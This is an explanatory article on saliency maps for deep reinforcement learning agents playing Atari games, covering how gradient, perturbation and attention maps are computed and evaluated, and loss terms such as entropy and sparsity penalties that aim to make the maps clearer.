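# Loss functions that make the saliency maps of deep reinforcement learning agents clearer

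## What saliency maps show about a trained agent, and why they are hard to read

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of numbers that records how much each pixel or region of an image affected a neural network's output. Researchers usually colour the grid and lay it over the image, so that the brightest parts are those that affected the output most. They developed the technique for image classifiers and later applied it to agents that learn to play video games from the screen. The maps of these agents are often blurred or speckled. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) suggested that training an agent with a custom loss function (the quantity that training minimises) could make its maps easier to read.

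### Agents that learn from images

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Games for the Atari 2600 console are a standard test for such agents. In these games, the state is the last few screen images, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is usually the change in score. The agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network. Some networks output the probabilities directly. Others estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking that action in that state, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

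Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from what the collected rewards imply. The usual loss does not measure whether a person could follow the agent's decisions. The inputs are also large. The standard preprocessing for Atari shrinks each screen from 160 × 210 pixels to 84 × 84, converts it to greyscale and stacks four images, so the network receives 28,224 numbers for each decision.

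### Gradient, perturbation and attention maps

The gradient map uses the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. For a network output f, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, and a pixel xᵢ, the map's value is

Mᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A large value at a pixel means that a very small change in that pixel would change the output a lot. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, so the map takes little computation.

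A perturbation map comes from altering the image and running the network again. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a version for Atari agents. They take the current frame I, make a blurred copy A(I), and mix the copy into the original around a point (i, j):

I′ = I·(1 − M) + A(I)·M

The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and falls off around it in a bell shape, so only a small patch loses its detail. If the patch holds the ball in the game of Pong, the ball smears out and its position becomes uncertain. The network then processes both frames, and the map's value at that point is half the squared change in the policy's output:

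S(i, j) = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π is the network's scores for the actions just before it converts them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues found that using the probabilities gave less sharp maps. Replacing π with the network's estimate of the state's value gives a second map, for the value. They repeated the procedure at every fifth pixel in each direction, for a total of 256 patches on their 80 × 80 frames, and enlarged the result to full size.

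An attention layer inside the agent's network assigns a weight to each image location and multiplies the features there by that weight, so locations with low weights contribute little to later layers. An attention map shows these weights drawn over the image. It is a built-in map because the network produces the weights as the agent acts, without the extra calculation that gradient and perturbation maps need. Those are post-hoc maps, calculated afterwards from a finished agent.

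A toy network with three input pixels shows how much the methods can disagree. Let Q = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃, and let the frame be x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.9, x₃ = 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Then Q = −0.7.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient map | Perturbation map, pixel set to black | Perturbation map, pixel set to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| x₂ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.005 |
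| x₃ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient map ranks x₁ first on every frame, because the derivatives depend only on the coefficients. Painting pixels black puts x₂ first, since x₂ is bright and removing it shifts Q by 0.9, compared with 0.2 for x₁. Painting them white puts x₁ first again. All three maps are correct, because each measures the effect of a different change. All three also leave x₃ dark, correctly, because x₃ cannot change Q. An attention map could still highlight it. If an attention layer in front of this formula gave x₃ a weight of 0.8 and the other two pixels 0.1 each, x₃ would be the brightest pixel on the map.

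### What a map can reveal

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents they had deliberately given a weakness. In three games, they added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to encode the move a strong expert agent was most likely to make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hint pixels. All the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. With the maps, they could tell them apart in all three games. This is good evidence for the method because the experimenters knew in advance what the agents relied on.

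The same researchers showed 31 students two Breakout agents, one of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who picked the control agent as the more robust player rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. The test was small and used only one pair of agents. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so part of the rise may be due to seeing the agents a second time.

With ordinary agents, nobody knows beforehand what the saliency map should show, so the map has to be interpreted. One Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. While it set up its winning shot, its map was bright on its own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because this opponent is fully predictable. The conclusion is plausible, but the map alone does not establish it. Atrey,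 Clary and Jensen (2020) later tested such interpretations experimentally.

### Why the maps are hard to read

Gradient maps are noisy. According to Greydanus and colleagues, this is because a gradient accounts for any combination of tiny changes to individual pixels, and most of these combinations produce images the game could never display. A network can still react strongly to such changes.

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared six gradient-based methods on agents of four designs, trained on Breakout, the submarine game Seaquest or both. Plain gradients mixed the important features with so much noise that the researchers judged the method very poorly suited to finding faults in an agent. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave the best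 and most stable maps, meaning that the highlights appeared on most frames of a video. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of one convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up, worked better than guided backpropagation on badly trained agents. However, its maps were often inverted, and it missed Seaquest's oxygen bar. Multiplying the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together gave very unstable results.

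The saliency maps were still useful in practice. One network scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest despite programming errors. The researchers found the errors only after guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates the state's value. A variant of Grad-CAM produced readable maps after 325 episodes of training, when most actions were still random, while the rewards showed no sign of learning until about episode 1,500.

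Grad-CAM can draw a separate map for each action, and Rosynski and colleagues expected it to highlight, for example, the fish that the submarine was about to dodge. They found no such link between the map and the action, which is the result that matters most for explanation. They also disputed an earlier finding by Adebayo and colleagues, from image classification, that guided backpropagation works much like an edge detector and reveals little of what the network has learned. They relied on judging the maps by eye, which is weak evidence because an edge detector also produces neat pictures of the objects on a screen.

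Attention maps are hard to read more because they are coarse than because they are noisy. The network that DeepMind published for Atari in 2015, still the usual starting point in this literature, reduces an 84 × 84 frame to a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell draws on a window of 36 × 36 pixels, about 18% of the frame. The ball in Breakout covers only a few pixels, so a high weight on one cell does not show which object in the window produced it. Smaller windows give sharper maps, but in experiments by Nikulin and colleagues, the agent with smaller windows also scored lower.

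Some clutter comes from the formula used to compute the map. The half-squared change used by Greydanus and colleagues sums the effects on all actions, so the map highlights anything that alters the agent's general prospects. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position in which white moves a bishop to b6 and traps the black rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in the trap, yet older methods mark it, because removing a queen changes the value of every move. The paper's method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into relative preferences. It then marks a piece only if removing it lowers the preference for the chosen move (by Δp) and leaves the preferences among the other moves nearly unchanged. If D is the shift among those other moves and K = 1/(1 + D), the map's value is the harmonic mean 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low whenever K or Δp is low.

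They then gave chess puzzles to forty club-strength players. The players solved 57% of them without a map and 72% with SARFA's maps. With the cluttered maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, they solved only 41%, which is worse than with no map at all.

The same chess position shows a limit of all formulas of this type. The move works because a knight on a4 protects the bishop. A saliency map can highlight both pieces, but it can't show that one protects the other. The same limit applies even to very simple functions. An agent with Q = x₁ + x₂ and an agent with Q = x₁ − x₂ have identical maps of gradient magnitude, with a 1 on each pixel, although the first depends on a sum and the second on a difference. In Breakout, a player mostly needs to know the difference between the positions of the ball and the paddle.

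### Three things that "better" can mean

A better saliency map can mean one that is sharper, more plausible or more faithful. Sharpness is how much the map concentrates on a few well-bounded regions. Plausibility is how well it matches what people think matters, for example where they look. Faithfulness is how well it matches what actually drives the agent's decision.

The agents with hint pixels show that a saliency map can be sharp, faithful or plausible without being all three. A faithful map of such an agent is bright on a few dots at the edge of the screen, where a human player would have no reason to look, so it is sharp but implausible. A map that always marked the ball would be sharp and plausible but unfaithful. Each property has its own measures, and a training method that improves one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

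**Sharpness.** The usual measure of concentration is entropy. Divide the map by its sum, so that its values pᵢ add up to 1, and compute

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A saliency map with everything on one pixel has an entropy of 0, and a uniform map over 84 × 84 pixels has the maximum, 12.8 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so fifty scattered over the screen have the same entropy as fifty in one compact patch, although only the patch looks clear to a viewer. Low entropy therefore shows that the saliency is concentrated, but not whether it forms well-bounded regions.

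For Atari, the reference for plausibility is *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a set of eye-tracking records from four amateur players. It covers 20 games, 117 hours of play and 328 million gaze samples, with an average tracking error of less than 1% of the screen's size. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, which matched each action to the right image and gave players time to look at everything they needed. The records therefore show where a small number of people look when they are not rushed. Nikulin and colleagues used an earlier release with 44 hours from 16 games.

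Three measures compare a map with such records. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled values over the points where players looked:

NSS = Σ fᵢŝᵢ / Σ fᵢ

with fᵢ the number of fixations on pixel i and ŝᵢ the rescaled map. Chance gives 0, and a score of 1 means that players looked at places one standard deviation brighter than average. For scale, a network that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict gaze reached between 4.7 and 8.4, depending on the game.

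The KL divergence treats the blurred gaze record f̄ and the map s̄ as two probability distributions and measures how far apart they are:

KL = Σ f̄ᵢ log(f̄ᵢ / s̄ᵢ)

A lower KL divergence is better. It grows very large when the map is near zero where players looked, so it heavily penalizes maps that miss those places. This matters for any method that sharpens maps. If a map puts all its weight on a single pixel of an 84 × 84 frame, its NSS is 84 when every fixation falls on that pixel and just below zero when none does. Its KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as the gaze record includes any other pixel, unless a small constant keeps the zeros out of the formula.

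The third measure is shuffled AUC. AUC is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms as one lowers the brightness threshold for counting a pixel as marked. It equals the chance that a fixated pixel is brighter than a comparison pixel, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. People tend to look at the middle of an image whatever it contains, so a blob in the centre would score well on plain AUC. Shuffled AUC draws the comparison pixels from places where people looked in other images, so the same blob scores 0.5. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, point out that AUC depends only on the order of the values and mostly ignores faint false alarms, whereas every false alarm lowers NSS. Rankings by these measures therefore often differ, as *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) reports, so anyone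 claiming better agreement with human gaze needs to name the measure used.

When no gaze records exist, researchers can compute AUC by treating the pixels inside labelled objects as the ones a saliency map should highlight. Puri and colleagues did the equivalent for chess, using 100 puzzles in which three experts had marked the important pieces. These comparisons also measure plausibility, so if an agent relies on the wrong piece, an accurate map of what it relies on will score badly.

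**Faithfulness.** Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued in *RISE* that comparing a saliency map with human judgement cannot establish whether the map shows the true cause of a decision, and proposed two automatic tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those brightest on the map, and records the network's output after each step. If the map is right, the output falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a large area indicates a good map.

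The toy network shows how the deletion test works and where it can mislead. In a new frame with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.9, Q = 0.8. Deleting pixels in the gradient map's order, x₁, x₂, x₃, gives outputs of 0.8, −0.2, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.15. The reverse order gives 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 0, with an average of 0.65, which is rightly a worse score. But the order x₁, x₃, x₂ averages 0.10 and beats the gradient map, even though it ranks the irrelevant x₃ above x₂, which matters. This happens because x₂ counts against the action, so deleting it raises Q. The test measures support for an output, so a map of everything that influences the output will score worse.

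These scores also depend on how sharp a map is. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion favours more spread-out maps, because they add secondary information to the empty image early, while deletion seems to favour sharper ones. A training method that only made maps more compact could therefore improve the deletion score and worsen the insertion score without making the maps any more or less truthful. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) accordingly treats a map as faithful when it does well on both.

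An agent's Q-value combines the value of the state with the extra value of the action, so *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) ran the insertion test separately for each, starting from both a black screen and a screen of random noise. It compared five perturbation methods on four games, with 1,000 states per game, and no method did well throughout. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 for the Q-value when the test started from black, against 0.53 for random maps. When it started from noise, they scored 0.54, below the 0.85 of random maps. Maps made with grey patches showed the reverse pattern. The choice of filler colour, which reordered the pixels in the toy example, can therefore also change the results for real agents, and a single faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which colour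 was used.

Huber and colleagues also applied a cruder check, which Adebayo and colleagues had devised for image classifiers. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the map changes. A map that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned, though one that changes may still be inaccurate. Most methods passed. Maps made with the formula of Greydanus and colleagues changed only slightly when the output layer, the one closest to the decision, became random, but they changed much more once the formula counted only the chosen action.

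### The proposal to train for clearer maps

The methods so far take the agent as given and look for a better way to draw its map. At the end of their paper, Nikulin and colleagues raised the possibility of training the agent so that its maps are clearer. They had one agent that played well but had coarse maps and another that had crisp maps but lower scores, and they asked how to get both high scores and crisp maps. They suggested an entropy penalty on the attention layers, or a term such as the KL divergence that would make several attention layers in one network agree with each other. They tested neither idea, and wrote only that custom loss functions could improve visualisations further and were a subject for later research.

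In general form, the idea is to minimise

L = L_RL + λ·C

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, C is a clarity term, meaning any added term that should make the map easier to read, and the penalty weight λ sets how strongly it counts. Researchers differ over what C should be. An entropy penalty makes diffuse attention expensive. Other terms act on the gradient map and push down the derivatives on pixels that do not matter, or train the agent to reach the same decision when it sees only the pixels its map marks. A further group uses records like Atari-HEAD and rewards agreement with human gaze, which builds plausibility into the training itself. Against all of these stands the view that the policy's loss should stay as it is, and that clearer maps should come from the network's design, from a better post-hoc method or from a second network that imitates the first.

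The disagreement is about two possible problems. A clarity term competes with reward for the same network weights, so it may reduce the agent's skill. Training can also lower C through any change that makes the map tidier, so a clearer map may no longer be faithful.

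## Penalising attention that is spread out

The most direct clarity term acts on an attention layer inside the agent and raises the loss when the layer spreads its attention weights over the whole screen. Concentrated weights make the map easy to read. They also limit what the agent can use, since locations with low weights contribute little to its decision. The term needs no human labels or extra passes through the network, and adds only one setting to tune, the penalty weight λ.

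Training on reward alone does little to concentrate the attention weights, because extra information seldom makes a decision worse during training. In *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained an attention network alongside a second network that predicts a player's next move in six Atari games. They report that without a sparsity term, the attention maps drift to full activation, because a fully active map passes on the most information.

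### Attention layers without a clarity term

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, added an attention layer to Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to deep Q-learning. They call the layer a region-sensitive module, and it works as follows:

1. Three convolutional layers turn the four stacked frames into 64 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells. The network then rescales the 64 numbers in each cell to unit length.
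2. Two small layers process each cell separately and give it two scores, one for each of two score maps.
3. A softmax turns each score map into weights that sum to 1. With zᵢ as the score of cell i, the weight is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
4. The network multiplies the features by each set of weights and adds the two results.
5. Rainbow's usual layers compute the Q-values from this sum, which keeps its 7 × 7 layout.

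In Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, a sigmoid replaced the softmax. The sigmoid gives each cell its own weight between 0 and 1, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1.

To draw a map, Yang and colleagues take the highest-scoring cell, differentiate its score with respect to the pixels and mark every pixel with a non-zero derivative. The marked pixels roughly outline that cell's window, which they concede is too large to pinpoint single objects. They still found that the two maps consistently highlighted different things. In the racing game Enduro, one map stayed on the player's car while the other followed the cars ahead. When 13 cars remained to be overtaken, the second map moved to the counter at the bottom of the screen. In fog it moved to the empty fields beside the track, and the agent sometimes hit other cars. These observations come from selected frames, but the fog example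 shows how such a map could help explain a failure.

The agent with the module beat the researchers' own rerun of Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied in Pong. The size of the gain depends on which Rainbow scores are used for comparison. In Space Invaders, the agent scored 19,670, while the rerun scored 3,001 and the published Rainbow scored 18,789. The researchers used three random seeds to set up the test games, rather than for separate training runs, so luck in training may account for part of the difference.

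The module in *Free-Lunch Saliency*, or FLS, is a smaller change to DeepMind's 2015 network. After the last convolutional layer, the network sets negative values to zero and passes the features to a few 3 × 3 convolutions. These give each cell a number x, which the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), turns into a positive weight. The network multiplies the cell's features by this weight and sends them on to the usual fully connected layers. The weights don't have to sum to 1. If every parameter in the module is zero, each cell gets the weight ln 2, about 0.69, so the module favours no cell over another. To draw the saliency map, Nikulin and colleagues shade each cell's window in proportion to its weight and add up the shading where windows overlap.

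FLS has two versions. Sparse FLS keeps DeepMind's convolutional layers, while Dense FLS uses layers with smaller windows, which gives the attention grid many more cells. The dense grid fits in a graphics card's memory only if the network sums the features over all cells after applying attention. This step, called sum-pooling, discards much of the information about where things are.

The researchers trained every design on six games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how much each update can change them. For each game and design, they trained five agents with different random seeds for 50 million steps and tested each one 8,192 times. The table gives the mean scores, including those of the module by Yang and colleagues, which the researchers retrained with PPO.

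| Game | No attention | Sparse FLS | Sparse FLS, pooled | Sparse FLS, normalised | Dense FLS, pooled | Region-sensitive module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 6,584 | 866 | 583 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 598 | 532 | 605 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 4,524 | 2,114 | 3,851 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 3,409 | 4,977 | 3,943 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,161 | 1,368 | 1,670 |
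| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 11,206 | 1,549 | 2,562 |

Sparse FLS scored as high as the network without attention or higher. Its largest gain, in Space Invaders, is the least certain, because the standard deviation of 13,230 is larger than the mean. Dense FLS produces crisp maps rather than the coarse ones of Sparse FLS, but it scored below the network without attention in five of the six games, with the largest shortfall in BeamRider.

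Sum-pooling also lowered the scores of Sparse FLS in all six games, so the clearer maps may not have caused the drop in reward. When both designs use pooling, Dense FLS scores higher in Breakout, Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, by margins that are small next to the variation in scores. It scores lower in Space Invaders and much lower in BeamRider, so the dense layers may themselves have lowered the scores there. The experiment does not show that crisp maps in general reduce reward. It also provides little evidence about how a penalty on spread would affect reward, because its maps are crisper due to smaller windows rather than more concentrated attention.

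The crisp maps did not agree better with human gaze either. NSS measures how bright a map is where players looked, and four designs each had the best NSS in at least one of the five games with gaze records. Dense FLS scored highest in Breakout (1.39) but fell below chance in Ms. Pac-Man (−0.14) and Space Invaders (−0.23). Its results also varied most between training runs.

In 2019, Mott, Zoran and colleagues published another agent that learned what to attend to from reward alone. Its recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, produces queries that several attention heads match against the image. According to Nikulin and colleagues, the agent performed comparably to the best agents of the time on Atari.

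Its maps are not always easy to read. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, compared them by eye with those of their own agent. In Space Invaders, one head highlighted the enemies too far to the top left and another too far to the bottom left. In Boxing, Ice Hockey and some other games that the agent had partly learned to play, they could not connect the highlights with the screen at all. They blame the overlapping windows of the convolutional layers. They are not neutral judges, since they designed a rival agent. But if they are right, a penalty on spread would not fix the problem, because attention on a single cell would still appear in slightly the wrong place on the screen.

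### Adding the entropy of the attention layer to the loss

The entropy penalty that *Free-Lunch Saliency* lists as an idea for later research had already had a trial. In May 2019, at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams carry out research projects, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues rebuilt the agent of Yang and colleagues with PPO in place of Rainbow. They then trained it to minimise

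L = L_PPO + λ·H(p), with H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where p is the output of the final attention layer. They argued that an attention layer is only as useful as the constraint on it, especially in networks that shrink the image. The arithmetic supports them. In DeepMind's network, neighbouring cells have overlapping windows, and nine well-placed cells are enough to cover the whole frame. An attention map could leave the other forty cells dark and still not exclude a single pixel.

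The effect of the penalty on training follows from its derivative. For a softmax, ∂pᵢ/∂zₖ = pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ), where δᵢₖ is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. Inserting this into the derivative of H gives

∂H/∂zₖ = −Σᵢ (ln pᵢ + 1)·pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ) = −pₖ(ln pₖ + H)

The terms without a logarithm cancel because the weights sum to 1. Training moves each score against this derivative, so the penalty changes zₖ by an amount proportional to λpₖ(ln pₖ + H). It raises zₖ if pₖ is larger than e^(−H) and lowers it if pₖ is smaller.

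If three cells have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their entropy is 1.03, so the threshold is 0.36. The brightest cell gains, with a push of +0.168λ, and the other two lose, with pushes of −0.052λ and −0.116λ. The three pushes sum to zero.

The penalty exerts no push on a perfectly even map, since every weight lies exactly on the threshold. The push grows as one cell's weight rises above the others. On a 7 × 7 grid with the remaining weight spread evenly, a cell with twice the average weight gets a push of 0.028λ, while a cell with a weight of 0.6 gets 1.03λ, nearly forty times as much. The formula doesn't depend on what a cell contains, so the penalty strengthens whichever cell is already bright, and only the reward term can favour the right one.

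Attention that lands in the wrong place by chance early in training could therefore stay there. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (2026) describes a related risk in robot control, where attention that starts at random can settle on irrelevant places because they still carry some useful information about the scene. Its remedy is a loss term that draws attention towards the point the robot's hand will reach next. The weight of this term falls steadily to zero during the first part of training.

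The entropy of a 7 × 7 map cannot exceed ln 49 = 3.89, so with λ = 0.0005, the value that the camp team singled out, the penalty adds at most 0.002 to the loss. The penalty's effect depends on the size of its gradient compared with the reward's gradient on the same network weights, so it may not be small even though the penalty is.

The value of λ also depends on the grid, since a finer grid has a higher maximum entropy. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses the same penalty in a classifier but avoids this problem by taking logarithms to the base of the number of attention weights, so that the entropy always lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, the camp team's λ would be about 0.0019.

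Anyone reading PPO code needs to keep this penalty apart from another entropy term. PPO agents commonly receive a bonus for entropy over actions, which *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026), for example, writes as a loss of −c·H(π), with c a positive coefficient and π the action probabilities. The minus sign means that training raises this entropy, which keeps the agent trying different actions. The attention penalty has a plus sign and concerns locations on the screen. Both can stand in the same loss:

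L = L_policy + L_value − c·H(π) + λ·H(p)

An agent trained with this penalty can focus on a few places and still be uncertain about which action to take. If the attention term were mistakenly given the same sign as the policy's entropy bonus, the agent would learn to spread its attention out, making its saliency maps less clear.

### What the six-game trial found

Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games for 10 million frames. They compared a baseline, with λ = 0, to agents trained with various positive values of λ. With λ = 0.0005, the agents learned as fast as the baseline. In every game except BeamRider, some value of λ clearly lowered the entropy of the attention without lowering the reward. The researchers concluded that the penalty rarely harms performance and sometimes improves it.

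The penalised maps had a few prominent peaks, which the team used to trace how features combine, something a heatmap cannot show. Starting from a peak, their program finds the features in the layer below that contributed most to it, then repeats the step for each of those features until it reaches the image. The result is a tree of the features that combine to produce the peak. The penalty therefore helps with building these trees as well as making the heatmap tidier, because a diffuse attention map offers no obvious place to start.

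However, the evidence for the penalty is thin. The drop in entropy shows only that training reduced what the penalty targets. The team judged clarity by watching videos of the maps. They did not compare the maps with human gaze, and they ran no deletion test or other check of whether the peaks drove the agent's actions. Their runs of 10 million frames were also too short to reveal any drawback that appears only when agents become highly skilled.

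They expected too strong a penalty to hurt, because it would stop the agent from relating objects that are far apart. For example, if an agent divides its attention evenly between the ball and the paddle, the entropy H is ln 2 = 0.69, and the agent can reduce it to zero by ignoring one of them. Doing so always lowers the penalty, although at λ = 0.0005 the reduction is only 0.00035. Whether the agent keeps attending to both objects depends on how much reward it would lose by ignoring one.

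### BeamRider and the problem of normalisation

None of the camp team's agents played BeamRider well. The team attributed this to short training, since their runs ended at about 10 million frames and the developers of PPO had reported that learning in this game begins only after about that many. The later Free-Lunch experiments cast doubt on that explanation. The same kind of module, trained with PPO for 50 million steps without any entropy penalty, still scored only 583, against 6,949 for the network without attention.

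Longer training is therefore not enough, and the penalty cannot be the main cause of the failure. The region-sensitive module can cope with the game, because Yang and colleagues scored 26,722 with it when they used Rainbow. Weights that sum to 1 do not explain the failure on their own, because the normalised version of Sparse FLS reached 6,584. Sparse FLS with 1 × 1 convolutions like the module's reached 6,870. No experiment has isolated the remaining differences, such as the rescaling of each cell's features to unit length. BeamRider is no use for judging the penalty, because an agent that never learns to play has no skill for the penalty to reduce.

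Entropy is defined for weights that sum to 1. FLS weights do not, so they would have to be normalised before an entropy penalty could be applied. When Nikulin and colleagues divided the FLS weights by their sum, scores fell in five of six games. The drops were slight in BeamRider and Breakout, but reached 37% in Ms. Pac-Man and 52% in Seaquest. An entropy penalty on normalised FLS would therefore start from a weaker agent.

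The entropy formula also fails when applied directly to separate sigmoid weights, like those Yang and colleagues used in three games. If every weight is 1, each term −1·ln 1 is zero, so a map that marks the entire screen would incur no penalty.

One way round the problem is to compute the entropy on a normalised copy. The network would multiply its features by the raw weights aᵢ, as FLS does now, and only the penalty would use pᵢ = aᵢ/A, where A is the sum of all the raw weights. The derivative is then

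∂H/∂aₖ = −(ln pₖ + H)/A

The threshold is the same as before. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves H unchanged, so the penalty would not interfere with the overall strength of the signal, which the network loses under the normalised version of FLS.

However, training can reduce the penalty on the normalised copy by turning one cell up instead of turning the rest down. Suppose one of 49 cells has a raw weight of 100 and each of the others a weight of 1. The entropy is 1.89, less than half the maximum, and the map shows a single bright peak. Yet the other 48 cells pass on their features exactly as they would in a network without attention. A softmax layer has a milder form of this weakness, because later layers can learn large weights that amplify faint features. Neither the camp project nor *Free-Lunch Saliency* tested an entropy penalty on a normalised copy, so it is not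 known whether it would preserve the scores of FLS.

### A term against collapse

A map can have low entropy on every frame and still be useless, for example if it always marks the same corner. An earlier agent, i-DQN, from *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018), has a loss term that deals with this problem, but its attention falls on stored vectors, called keys, rather than on pixels. For each action, the network has 20 keys, each with a fixed value between −25 and 25. It turns the frame into a vector of the same length, compares this vector with the keys and assigns them attention weights with a softmax. The Q-value is the weighted average of the keys' values. A decoder network can turn each key into an image that shows what kind of screen it stands for.

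The loss has four parts. The usual Q-learning error and a second error for the whole distribution of returns each have a weight of 1 and teach the agent to play. The distributional error appeared to matter more for high scores. A reconstruction error, with a weight of 0.05, requires the decoder to recover the frame from its vector, without which the pictures of the keys would mean little. A diversity error has a weight of 0.01 and the form

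‖AAᵀ − I‖²

where each row of the matrix A holds the attention weights for one frame in a training batch and I is the identity matrix. The diagonal of AAᵀ reaches 1 only if each frame puts all its weight on one key, so this part penalises spread, much as entropy does. The other entries are zero only if different frames use different keys.

For two frames and 20 keys, the penalty is 1.81 if both frames spread their weight evenly over the keys, 2 if both put all their weight on the same key, and 0 if each puts all its weight on a different key. Using the same key for both frames is therefore penalised slightly more than spreading the weight evenly, whereas an entropy penalty would not penalise it at all. Annasamy and Sycara report that without this term the network can settle early on a small set of keys. The term would need changes before it could be used on maps of the screen, since a Breakout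 agent has good reason to attend to the paddle on every frame.

Tests of the reconstruction error provide a rare measurement of the trade-off between legibility and reward. Raising the error's weight from 0.05 to 0.5 produced better pictures, but the score in Ms. Pac-Man fell by about 45%, to 3,245. With a weight of 5, it fell to 3,013. Multiplying both learning errors by ten instead lowered the score by about 12%, but the pictures were poor and some lacked the game's objects. These results are averages of three runs on one game.

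Annasamy and Sycara also checked whether the pictures accounted for the agent's behaviour. They chose actions by comparing each frame with the pictures instead of the keys. These actions matched the agent's at most 31% of the time, whereas random choice among the nine moves would match about 11% of the time. The pictures therefore carry some information about the policy but don't explain most of its choices.

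### Sparsity losses in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents mostly limit the total amount of attention instead of penalising its entropy. Krauss and Yairi give their attention network a target for the map's average weight, for example 5%, and penalise maps that exceed it. Early in training, they also penalise maps that fall below it. The target is an input to the network, so a user can change it after training to get a sparser or fuller map of the same frame.

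Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, use a target inside the policy itself. Their network has several attention layers, and information from one part of the image can reach the decision indirectly through another part, so the map of a single layer could miss it. They let the network switch each attention link on or off and count the open paths through all the layers. The loss is

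L_mask = E[(α − n/μ)²]

with n the number of open paths, μ the greatest possible number and α the target share, normally 0.05. The square penalises too few paths as well as too many, which guards against a network that closes everything.

Horsch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, and tested them on levels the agents had not seen. Over ten seeds, the sparse agents generalised significantly better than ordinary PPO agents and agents that mask the input image. The gain was large in Dodgeball, where few parts of the screen matter at any moment. The researchers expect less benefit in maze-like games, where the right move depends on almost the whole image. Their aim was better play on new levels, and the maps were a by-product. The result strengthens the case for sparse attention because the penalty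 can improve generalisation, apart from any effect on the maps.

The results of *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) are more mixed. It uses DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. *TaskSense* lays an 8 × 8 grid of weights over the image before the network encodes it and penalises the average weight, with λ = 0.1. Setting every weight to zero would minimise this penalty, so the paper adds a loss for predicting the agent's last action from the change between two frames, which the network cannot do if all the weights are zero.

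Islam and Huber tested their agent on six tasks with simulated moving bodies, using five seeds. On plain backgrounds, its mean return was 708, against 777 for the original DreamerV3. The difference was under 2% on three tasks, but the new agent scored 15%, 17% and 35% lower on the other three. Islam and Huber describe these results as matching the original. With random photographs in the background, the new agent did better on all six tasks, with a mean of 490 against 397. The effect of selective attention in these tests thus depended on whether the image contained much to ignore. The comparison does not isolate the penalty, because the new agent also reconstructs only the parts of the image it attends to.

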